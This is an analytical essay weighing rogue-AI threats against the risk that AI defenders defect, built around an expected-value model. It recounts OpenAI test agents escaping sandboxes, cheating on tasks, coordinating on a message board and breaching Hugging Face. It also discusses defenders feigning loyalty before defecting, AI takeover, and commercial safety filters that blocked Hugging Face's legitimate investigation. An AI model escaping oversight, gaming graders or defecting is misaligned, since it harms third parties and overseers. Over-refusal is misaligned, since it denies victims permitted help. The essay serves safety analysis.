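# Weighing the threat of rogue AI against the risk that AI defenders defect

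## What is being weighed when AI is put in charge of defence against AI?

AI systems can now break into computer networks with little human direction, and the people who protect those networks use AI systems too. If a far more capable AI attacked humanity, other AI systems might be the strongest defence available. But nobody can yet verify that such defenders would stay loyal, and a disloyal one could do more harm than the original attack. Anyone organising the defence must therefore weigh the danger of facing the attack without strong help against the danger of giving power to AI systems that may defect. Both dangers were present on a small scale in an incident in July 2026.

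### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, meaning they took long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each step. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It is very hard, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks.

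OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck escaped these restrictions and looked for solutions elsewhere. Over several days they broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, guessing that the answers might be there. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

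The agents coordinated by leaving notes on a shared internal service, which turned into a message board where they traded discoveries and divided up the work. Some began to call themselves a "swarm". Two nonprofits that study AI risk, Redwood Research and METR, examined the agents' records without taking payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

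The agents also changed one another's minds. One paused after reasoning that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused outright after seeing the board, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The effort was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the right answer to their task. They had found it by cheating and believed that the automatic grader would check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

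OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that it had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it puts on its public models, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It also did not use its reasoning monitors, which read a model's written thoughts for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since it is based on the monitors as they stood in late August, after weeks of studying the incident.

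Ordinary network alarms were working, but people misjudged what they showed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an alert on 27 June led responders to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service that hosted the board and wiped the board without understanding what it was. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

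Hugging Face, meanwhile, was defending itself with AI and did not know whose agents it was facing. Its alert system uses language models to pick real signals out of the daily noise, which is how it discovered the intrusion. Staff had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the job to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on their own machines. The reconstruction took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

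### Rogue, misaligned, disloyal

Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word "rogue", as many people would. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests. OpenAI's agents fit this definition in a limited way. No human directed the break-in, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, but the agents were trying to get exam answers, and OpenAI could shut the evaluation down once it understood what was happening. The worrying case is a more capable rogue AI with larger aims, which people might fail to stop.

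An AI defender is an AI system assigned to detect, block or fight a rogue AI and given the access to do so. The models that sorted Hugging Face's alerts were modest examples.

A system is misaligned if it has goals or dispositions that would lead it, in some situations, to act against its principals, the people on whose behalf it works. A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the situation. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is good news for ChatGPT's users but less comforting for anyone choosing a defender, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, and nobody can fully rehearse a real attack by a rogue AI.

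A defender defects if it joins the attacker, stands aside, or seizes power itself. The commercial models that were useless to Hugging Face did not defect. Their makers had installed filters to keep criminals from using the models, and the filters blocked the victim instead. But Hugging Face still got no help when it needed it, just as if the models had stood aside. A defender can fail its principals because it is disloyal or because it is restrained too tightly, and measures against disloyalty tend to make excessive restraint more likely.

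Delegation means giving AI defenders the authority to act. Hugging Face had AI sort alerts and read logs. A disloyal model could have hidden some of the damage or misused the passwords in the logs. It could have done much more harm if it had been authorised to cut off servers, replace software or strike back at the attacker.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the underlying dilemma in 2022. He imagined a cautious company called Magma that expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. It has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Magma does not know whether its systems would pursue the goals it intends. If it deploys them and they do not, they may take control from humanity, and Magma will have caused the catastrophe. Karnofsky called this action risk.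 He used the term inaction risk for the danger that, if Magma holds back, another developer, quite possibly a less careful one, will deploy a dangerous system.

Defence is one of the main reasons Karnofsky gave for deploying AI. Safe systems could find and patch security holes that dangerous systems would otherwise exploit, and raise the alarm when another AI behaved suspiciously. If they were used throughout the economy, a dangerous system would have to compete with them for money and influence. But he was describing systems that Magma had good grounds to trust. If those grounds were poor and a reckless rival was about to deploy, he allowed that it might be right to run a real risk of catastrophe rather than do nothing. He considered this a last resort, and warned that people facing the decision will be biased towards believing the world is better off if they act first.

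Lowering one of these risks can raise the other, most obviously when it takes time. Every month that Magma spends on testing makes it less likely to release a misaligned system but gives its rivals another month to catch up. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the racers, and a racer who slows down may let a careless one get ahead.

Control over a defender involves the same trade-off. A defender that needs a person's approval before each step has few chances to do harm, but it will be slow against an attacker that takes thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. That would remove the human delay, but it would also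 remove the person who might notice that the AI ordering the shutdown was wrong or disloyal.

A defender strong enough to beat an advanced attacker must be able to do much of what the attacker does, such as finding unknown flaws, moving through networks and working for days without supervision. Building one therefore adds another system that could do those things for the wrong side.

Some measures lower both risks. Better isolation for test machines, which OpenAI has begun to introduce, makes it harder for a company's own models to get out and limits what an intruder can reach. If a careful developer gives away an alignment method, it may make a careless developer's systems safer too. These measures are worth taking whatever one believes about AI defenders. The hard choice is what to do about the danger that remains, which restraint by one company will not remove. OpenAI expects many other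 models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

Karnofsky's company was deciding whether to release a new technology. Someone who expects an attack by a rogue AI has a narrower decision. The attacker may come from anywhere, so the question is how much of the defence to hand to AI. Action risk is then the risk that the AI defenders themselves cause the disaster, and inaction risk is the risk of losing to the attacker for lack of AI defenders.

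### Four inputs and four options

AI already does a fair amount of defensive work. While OpenAI was reviewing the July incident, its models found further flaws in the third-party software that the agents had exploited, and the company reported them to the vendor. AI systems also sort security alerts, reconstruct attacks, read the reasoning of other AI systems and review their actions before they take effect. OpenAI argues for more of this, with models that find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. Hugging Face says defenders should keep an open-weight model at hand, a lesson it had to learn in the middle of an attack. Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions, though that does not make either of them wrong.

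How much of the defence to entrust to AI depends on how likely the defenders are to be misaligned, how closely their misalignment is tied to the attacker's, how much capability they add, and how much people lose if they defect. A short formula can combine these four factors into an expected value. The July incident gives a first, rough idea of each.

The time OpenAI took to recognise misalignment in its own models is the most telling detail about how likely misalignment is. OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning on file, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It concluded only later that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks had driven the incident.

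The attacker and a prospective defender came from the same developer. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. In response, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from the July case that when one copy of a model turns bad in a given situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He therefore wants agents to be monitored by different models, ideally from a different family. Hugging Face ended up with something like this by accident, when the filters led it to use GLM-5.2.

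The capability gain Hugging Face reports is speed, with work taking hours instead of days. Speed matters when an intruder is still active, but this falls well short of showing that human defenders would have lost without AI, because nobody ran the same defence with human analysts alone.

The possible loss from defection looks large even on this evidence. The agents began inside sealed test environments with almost no permissions, and within two weeks they had administrator control of a research cluster. A defender might have that sort of control from its first day, because its job would require it.

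The people in charge then have four options. Full delegation lets AI defenders act across the whole defence without waiting for approval. Partial delegation limits their tasks, access or time. For example, a model may search code for flaws while an engineer approves each repair, or it may hold administrator rights on only one network and only during an attack. With no delegation, people fight the rogue AI using conventional software and any other means they have. Later delegation means waiting until someone can verify that the defenders are aligned, and accepting a weaker defence until then.

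People who refuse to delegate defence to AI in quiet times may change their minds when they are losing, and they will then use whichever system is available. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 during an emergency, after its first choice had failed. The company advises others to vet a model and have it ready before an incident.

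## How can the choice be written as an expected-value calculation?

An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Comparing delegation with no delegation requires a score for each outcome and a probability for each route to it. The model below uses illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured, to show which beliefs about AI defenders would change the decision.

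Survival has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, so the expected value of a policy is the probability of surviving under it. The model covers one fixed period, in which a rogue AI attacks once or not at all. People choose either full delegation or no delegation before they know whether an attack will come. Real handovers come in degrees, as the essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* stresses, but two options are enough to show how the inputs combine.

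### Building the formula

Suppose first that people do without AI defenders. A rogue AI attacks with chance t, and people survive the attack with chance s0. If no attack comes, they survive for certain. The value of not delegating is therefore

(1 − t) + t s0 = 1 − t(1 − s0)

If they delegate and no attack comes, the only danger is the defenders. Let q0 be the chance that the defenders are misaligned in that case, and d the chance that misaligned defenders cause a catastrophe. The chance that people survive is then 1 − q0 d.

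If an attack does come, the chance that the defenders are misaligned is qA, which may differ from q0. Misaligned defenders defect during the attack with chance k, and the model treats this as fatal. Otherwise the defenders fight, and people survive with chance s1. That covers aligned defenders and also misaligned ones that go on doing their job. The chance of surviving an attack is then s1(1 − qA k), and the value of delegating is

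(1 − t)(1 − q0 d) + t s1(1 − qA k)

Subtracting the value of not delegating gives the condition for delegation to be the better choice:

t[s1(1 − qA k) − s0] > (1 − t) q0 d

The left side is the chance of an attack multiplied by the improvement that defenders bring during one, after an allowance for defection. The right side is the harm from having defenders when no attack comes. This harm is what Karnofsky's essay *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* calls action risk. Action risk also appears inside the bracket on the left, because defenders can turn on people during an attack too.

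Other formal work starts from the same trade-off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also compares expected values. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that giving an AI more information raises both the good it can do if it is aligned and the harm it can do if it isn't.

### A worked case

This example assumes a 10% chance of attack (t = 0.10). People alone would survive half of all attacks (s0 = 0.5), and with loyal defenders they would survive 90% (s1 = 0.9). The defenders have a 5% chance of being misaligned if no attack comes (q0 = 0.05) and a 20% chance if one does (qA = 0.20). Misaligned defenders defect in half of all attacks (k = 0.5) and cause a catastrophe 20% of the time when there is no attack (d = 0.2).

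The left side of the condition is 0.10 × [0.9 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.5) − 0.5], which comes to 0.031. The right side is 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.009. The left is larger, so people should delegate.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible futures, 100 contain an attack. Without AI defenders, 50 of those 100 end in catastrophe, and the other 900 futures are safe.

In the 900 quiet futures, which were all safe without defenders, the defenders are misaligned in 45 and cause a catastrophe in 9. In the 100 futures with an attack, they are misaligned in 20 and defect in 10, and all 10 end in catastrophe. They fight in the remaining 90 and lose in 9. The total is 28 catastrophes, compared with 50 without delegation.

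Perfectly loyal defenders would have left only 10 catastrophes, so disloyalty adds 18. In this case, 9 of those happen in quiet times and 9 during attacks. Defenders defect in 10 attacks, but people would have lost one of those even if the defenders had stayed loyal.

### How large must the threat be?

Doctors face a decision of the same form when a patient may have a disease and the treatment is dangerous. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer concluded that if no further test is available, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not.

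The same formula gives the break-even threat, the value of t at which both policies are equally good, when "attack" replaces "disease" and "delegate" replaces "treat". The benefit B becomes s1(1 − qA k) − s0, which is 0.31 in the worked case, and the harm H becomes q0 d, which is 0.01. The benefit is 31 times the harm, so the break-even threat is 1/32, or about 3%. For anyone who accepts the other numbers and thinks an attack is more likely than that, delegating is the better policy.

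The 3% threshold depends heavily on the other inputs. The table varies one of them at a time.

| Change to the worked case | Left side | Right side | Break-even threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.009 | 3% |
| People alone survive only 10% of attacks (s0 = 0.1) | 0.071 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Misaligned defenders always defect in an attack (k = 1) | 0.022 | 0.009 | 4% |
| Misaligned defenders always cause a catastrophe when no attack comes (d = 1) | 0.031 | 0.045 | 14% |
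| People alone survive 80% of attacks (s0 = 0.8) | 0.001 | 0.009 | 50% |

In the last row, the defenders are exactly as trustworthy as before, but people can do nearly as well without them. The remaining benefit is so small that even a one-in-three chance of attack would not justify the danger of using them. In this example, the strength of the alternative matters at least as much as the defenders' loyalty, which arguments about relying on AI defenders tend to focus on.

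Medical research also gives a reason to read t carefully. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the threshold formula works only if the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may need anticoagulants, which prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who defines the disease as having another clot will count that clot twice, once in the probability and again in the harm.

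The same mistake is easy to make with rogue AI. Many published forecasts give the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, not the chance that it will attack. In the worked case without defenders, the chance of attack is 10% and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Entering the 5% as t would subtract the attacks people can beat unaided twice, which would shrink the advantage of delegating from 22 futures in 1,000 to 6.

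Djulbegovic and colleagues say doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. One explanation they offer is that patients may mind a harm from treatment more than an equal harm from the disease. People could likewise mind being destroyed by defenders they had appointed more than being destroyed by an attacker. In the worked case, the decision reverses if they count a catastrophe caused by their own defenders as a little more than twice as bad as one caused by the attacker. That weighting makes some sense for an official who will have to answer for the decision, but it is harder to justify on behalf of the victims, for whom the two catastrophes are the same.

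### When no threat is large enough

In the worked case, a bigger threat always strengthens the argument for delegation, but this is not true in general. Consider a second case where everything else is the same, but the defenders are misaligned in 60% of the futures with an attack (qA = 0.6) and misaligned defenders defect 90% of the time (k = 0.9).

In an attack, the chance that the defenders defect is now 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. People survive only if the defenders fight and win, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.46, or about 41%, compared with 50% if people fought on their own. The left side of the condition is negative and the right side can't be, so no value of t makes delegation the better choice. A larger threat makes delegation worse, because the defenders do most of their damage during an attack.

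Delegation fails in this way whenever

qA k > 1 − s0/s1

With s0 = 0.5 and s1 = 0.9, the limit is 0.44. People should fight without the defenders if they expect them to defect in more than 44% of attacks, however frightening the attacker is. If k is below 0.44, even defenders that are certain to be misaligned pass this test, because they will still fight in most attacks.

The limit depends on the ratio of s0 to s1, so people who are unlikely to survive alone can rationally accept very unreliable defenders. If people alone would survive only one attack in ten, the limit rises to 0.89, and the defenders that were worse than useless in the previous example become worth having. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that it becomes less feasible to avoid deferring to AI systems as they become more capable. If so, s0 will fall over time, and people will have reason to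 accept defenders they would now reject, even if those defenders are no more trustworthy.

Delegating may still end well even when the calculation favors not delegating. With the treacherous defenders just described, people survive in about 932 futures out of 1,000 if they delegate and 950 if they do not. *Types of Handoff to AIs* imagines governments bringing AI into the military although the evidence has not ruled out that it is scheming against them, and considers it plausible that things would work out anyway. In this model they usually would, mainly because most futures contain no attack. A run of good years would therefore be weak evidence that the decision was sound.

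The limit depends on the harsh assumption that defection in an attack is always fatal. Economists have studied a milder version of the problem in insurance, where the insurer may be bankrupt when the claim arrives. In *Optimal insurance with counterparty default risk*, Biffis and Millossovich (2012) explain that such a buyer bears the uncompensated loss and has also wasted the premium. Bankruptcy may also come just when the buyer is poorest. They cite Doherty and Schlesinger's 1990 result that full insurance is never the best choice if a bankrupt insurer pays nothing. In their own model, the buyer can recover some fraction of the insurer's assets.

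The answer changes if we make a similar allowance here and suppose that people still have a 25% chance of surviving an attack after their defenders defect, perhaps because the defenders stand aside instead of joining in. The limit rises from 0.44 to about 0.62. Defenders that defect in 54% of attacks now improve the odds slightly, from 50% to 55%, and delegation is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds about 17%. The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because a bankrupt insurer only fails to pay, while defenders that join the attacker leave people worse off than if they had never had defenders. That possibility is why there is a limit on delegation at all.

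### Two meanings of correlation

People who worry about AI defenders often say that the defenders' misalignment may be correlated with the attacker's. This can mean two things, which are separate in the model.

One is that a rogue AI attack is evidence that something has gone wrong with how people build AI, and the same thing may have gone wrong with the defenders. In the model, this makes qA larger than q0.

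The numbers in the worked case could arise as follows. The usual methods of aligning AI have a hidden flaw in 130 of the 1,000 futures and are sound in the other 870. Attacks are more common where the methods are flawed, occurring in 40 of those 130 futures compared with 60 of the other 870. In those 60, somebody has built a rogue system through carelessness or malice. Defenders are misaligned in half of the futures with the flaw and in none of the others.

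Of the 100 futures with an attack, then, 20 have misaligned defenders, compared with 45 of the 900 without one. These are the 20% and 5% in the worked case. The rate is higher in futures with an attack because an attack is evidence that alignment methods are flawed, not because the attacker corrupts the defenders. The value of qA therefore depends on how much different alignment techniques fail together, an empirical question that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines.

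The other meaning concerns behaviour. During an attack, misaligned defenders may side with the attacker or use the confusion to seize power for themselves, and k is the chance that they do. The attack makes treachery more likely only if k is larger than d, the chance that the same defenders would cause a catastrophe without an attack. In the worked case it does, because k is 50% and d is 20%.

Either qA or k can be high while the other is low. Defenders that share a base model with the attacker might well share its misalignment, but still fight it if their goals conflict with its own. Defenders from an unrelated developer might be no more suspect after an attack than before, but the few misaligned ones might see the attacker as their best chance of escaping human control. The risk of defection during an attack depends on the product of qA and k, so a low value for either keeps the risk low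 even if the other is high.

Bank regulators draw a comparable distinction. When a bank trades with another firm, the firm may go bankrupt owing it money. The danger is worst when the debt is largest just as bankruptcy becomes likely, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) calls wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when firms become more likely to default as the whole market moves. This is like a rise in qA, since a bad state of the world produces attackers and bad defenders together. Specific wrong-way risk comes from the deal itself, for instance when a company has promised to pay out if its own share price collapses. This is loosely like k, since the event that makes people need their defenders also gives the defenders an opportunity to betray them.

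Using a single average in place of qA and q0 can reverse the recommendation. The treacherous defenders in the earlier example are misaligned in 60% of futures with an attack and 5% of those without, which averages to 10.5% over all futures. An analyst who used that average throughout would expect about 37 catastrophes in 1,000 futures with delegation and 50 without, and would recommend delegating. The correct figure with delegation is 68, so delegating is the worse choice.

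The mistake is even more tempting once an attack has begun. At that point t no longer matters, and people need only compare s1(1 − qA k) with s0. If they judge the defenders by their record in quiet times and use 5% for the chance of misalignment, they will put their chance of survival at 86%. The real chance is 41%, and they would do better without the defenders. Hugging Face had to choose its AI tools in July 2026 before it knew whose agents had broken in, so it could not yet tell which models the attack had cast doubt on.

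### What the model leaves out

Scoring every catastrophe as 0 ignores large differences between them. Losing to a rogue AI might kill millions of people and still leave a society that could recover, while a takeover by defenders who already control the infrastructure might be permanent. If losing to the attacker scores 0.5 and every catastrophe caused by the defenders still scores 0, the break-even threat in the original worked case rises from 3% to nearly 9%. Delegation remains the better choice at a 10% chance of attack, but only by a small margin. If the attacker is more likely to do permanent damage, the adjustment lowers the break-even threat instead.

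The model also covers only one period, with at most one attack. All of its probabilities have to refer to the same period, and they grow at different rates as that period lengthens. If the worked case describes one year and the yearly risks stay constant, the chance of at least one attack rises from 10% to 41% over five years. Over five years without an attack, the chance that misaligned defenders cause a catastrophe rises from 20% to 67%.

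Repeated attacks would also give people evidence about whether the defenders are aligned. If the defenders protect people throughout one attack, the chance that they are misaligned should fall from 20% to 11% in the worked case. This assumes that a misaligned defender would have been as ready to betray people in that attack as in any other. One that was waiting for a better opportunity would also protect people this time, and would gain trust by doing so.

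The calculation also assumes that t stays the same whether or not people delegate, but strong defenders might discourage attacks. If the treacherous defenders halved the chance of attack, from 10% to 5%, and all other inputs stayed the same, there would be about 39 catastrophes in 1,000 futures with them and 50 without them. Delegation would reduce the number of catastrophes even though the defenders would make each attack more dangerous, because there would be fewer attacks. However, this deterrence depends on attackers wrongly believing that the defenders would protect people. It is least likely to work on the attacker that matters most, a rogue AI that understands the defenders well enough to expect their help.

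Delegation can also create threats. An attacker might steal the defenders or learn to imitate them, and a rival government might see a powerful defence as preparation for an attack and hurry to deploy something less safe. In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer describes AI systems built to hunt down a rogue AI as speculative, and warns that they could bring new dangers, including loss of control, and might not work against a sophisticated opponent. Part of that danger is already in the model as q0 d, and the rest would raise t, the chance of attack. In the worked case, delegation would have to raise t from 10% to about 22% to cancel the whole benefit of the defenders. If s0 is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the defenders do more harm than good even if t stays the same.

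## Can people defend against advanced AI without AI defenders of similar ability?

The capability gain is how much loyal AI defenders would raise the chance of surviving an attack, from s0 without them to s1 with them. In the worked case it was 40 percentage points, and a much smaller gain would have made delegation the worse choice. Nobody can measure s0 or s1, because no rogue AI has yet seriously attacked humanity, but the evidence suggests that the gain depends mostly on the attacker. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents in July 2026 once it understood what they were doing. Without strong AI on their side, people would probably lose to a rogue AI that was far more capable than they are and had already spread around the world.

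### Why defenders might need equally capable AI

An attacker can overwhelm people without being cleverer than they are. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. In the July incident, 700 agents joined the attack on a single company. A security team that reads every alert itself cannot keep up with an attack of that size for long.

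*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes the stronger claim that a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against, though perhaps at a higher or lower level. If this is right, nobody can use weak AI to defend against strong AI. The post is short and its author calls it "not well argued for", but it spells out an assumption behind much of the debate. A hacker and a security engineer both have to know how operating systems and networks work and fail, and both have to search for weaknesses. The defender has to search first if one successful attack would be fatal. Even a lopsided war includes many evenly matched fights, since an occupying army and a guerrilla force both need soldiers who can shoot.

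Defenders also have to obey the law, while a rogue AI can rob a bank, rent servers with the money and blackmail an engineer. The rogue AI may need to win in only one area, so excellent network security is little help if it can get somebody to make a pathogen. But these handicaps apply to AI defenders as well as human ones, so they lower both s0 and s1 and don't by themselves increase the gain.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

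The same post also contains a good argument against its own thesis. Defenders can rule out whole categories of flaws without finding each one, which makes it easier to deny an attacker the single flaw they need. In formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in certain ways, which takes very different skills from hacking. Simpler measures work on the same principle. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends stricter default settings and multi-factor authentication because they improve security even when a particular fix is late.

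Defenders own the hardware too, so they can cut the power to a data centre or split a network into parts that cannot reach each other. They can also use more computing power. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather it from scattered devices and get past their defences, while its opponents have whole data centres. This advantage shrinks if the rogue AI starts out inside a developer's data centre, as OpenAI's agents did.

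A rogue AI that is still gathering strength has to stay hidden, which gives defenders many chances to catch it. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) quotes a former colleague's remark that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. Barak was writing mainly about people who misuse AI. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from a model needs to get past its refusals only once, but must avoid detection with every request.

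Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, stress that computation, information theory and physics would constrain even a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability. They are optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that, if they are right, the same safeguards would stop a company or a rogue state that tried to seize power with an obedient superintelligence, and even open-source AI would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has built such safeguards yet, and this is a lot to expect of them.

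Most of these advantages depend on work done before an attack, and AI can do much of that work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI to verify code, watch for rogue systems, and improve disease surveillance and vaccines. In the expected-value model, some of this work raises s0 but not s1. If an AI writes a proof that a program is secure, a simple checker can confirm the proof, and the AI doesn't have to be running or loyal when the attack comes.

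### Could aligned AI keep a rogue one in check?

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, believes that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence. He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present arsenal. Today it is poor and isolated because other states are so much stronger. He concludes that the threat from an attacker depends on its power relative to everyone else's.

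Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people can spend on attack, defence or ordinary business. Policing and defence now have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states do. If AI multiplies the strength of both sides and defenders keep their lead, Barak expects the balance to hold. He accepts that the multiplier may be larger for attackers, but not infinitely larger. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

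Barak therefore rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak thinks that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. Bostrom assumed that governments can do little to prevent such devastation, but Barak answers that the COVID-19 lockdowns showed how quickly and harshly governments can act.

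One weakness in this argument is that a defence can be possible in principle and still come too late. Antibiotics cure plague, but nobody in 1348 could have invented them in time. People also need a defence against every catastrophic technology, and fast AI progress could bring several within a few years. If people have a 90% chance of coping with each of five such technologies, and the chances are independent, they have only a 59% chance of coping with all five. North Korea is an imperfect example, because it has never tried to destroy everybody else.

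Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, sees the main danger in the power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than in AI going rogue. If he is right, defenders would have to stop not only a rogue AI but also every small group that could now build a terrible weapon, including groups whose AI systems were perfectly obedient.

On delegation, Barak's argument mostly supports a high value of s1. He accepts that people would be doomed if the only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity, which puts s0 close to zero. His optimism depends on aligned systems being stronger than misaligned ones. That makes loyal AI defenders extremely valuable, but his argument doesn't help people find out whether their defenders are loyal.

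### Emergency options without strong AI

Vermeer examined three options the United States could use alone, at short notice and with global effect, against a rogue AI that was spreading across the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He found none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out the electronics the AI runs on. At full strength, the pulse can induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But buildings weaken it. Windowless metal walls cut the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, with pauses to let the atmosphere recover.

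Other nuclear powers might well mistake this for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck power grids that people need to keep fighting. A rogue AI with backups or shielded robots could come out of the exchange better off than its opponents.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

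- The largest network operators could all stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- The operators of the root servers, which underpin the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use the numerical addresses directly.
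- Workers could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

Any of these might slow the AI's spread, but none would remove it from the machines it already occupied. People would still have to do that, and without using the internet to coordinate. A shutdown would also cut off any AI defenders that worked over the network, so the two kinds of defence may conflict.

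Vermeer's third option is specialised AI. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI. A hunter/killer has to break into computers, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain aligned or under human control. Vermeer suspects the last two requirements may be mutually exclusive, because a system without the rogue AI's independence might lose to it. Even an off switch could be a liability if the rogue AI found it. In the model's terms, restraints that make defection less likely may also lower s1.

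He still judges AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, partly because their advantage in computing power might make up for the restraints. But all three options are poor, and his main conclusion is that people must prevent the crisis.

Vermeer's paper covers only the worst stage of an attack and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which could be enough while the rogue AI is still in one place. The value of s0 therefore depends heavily on how early people notice. It may be close to 1 for an AI that is still inside its developer's machines, while something nearer 0.1 than 0.5 seems reasonable for the attacker he describes. Planning could raise the second figure, since governments take too long to coordinate if they only start during a crisis. Officials can at least rehearse their part. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues,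 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND ran the same scenario four times, with participants playing senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### The record in cyber defence

AI defenders have their longest measurable record in computer security. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether agents find more software flaws when they cooperate. It told 45 agents, each with its own machine and access to a shared forum, to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a group running Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, found 266 flaws. Independent agents running the same model found 21, but they processed only about a quarter as much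 text.

Cooperation accounts for less of that difference than it seems to. About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the group and the independent agents found flaws at similar rates for the amount of text processed.

The two searches used the same model but had only 12 flaws in common, so the larger one missed 9 of the 21 that the smaller one found. A defender who fixes every flaw that one enormous search finds still can't assume that an equally capable attacker will find nothing.

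Anthropic has also given Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who with Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June. By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

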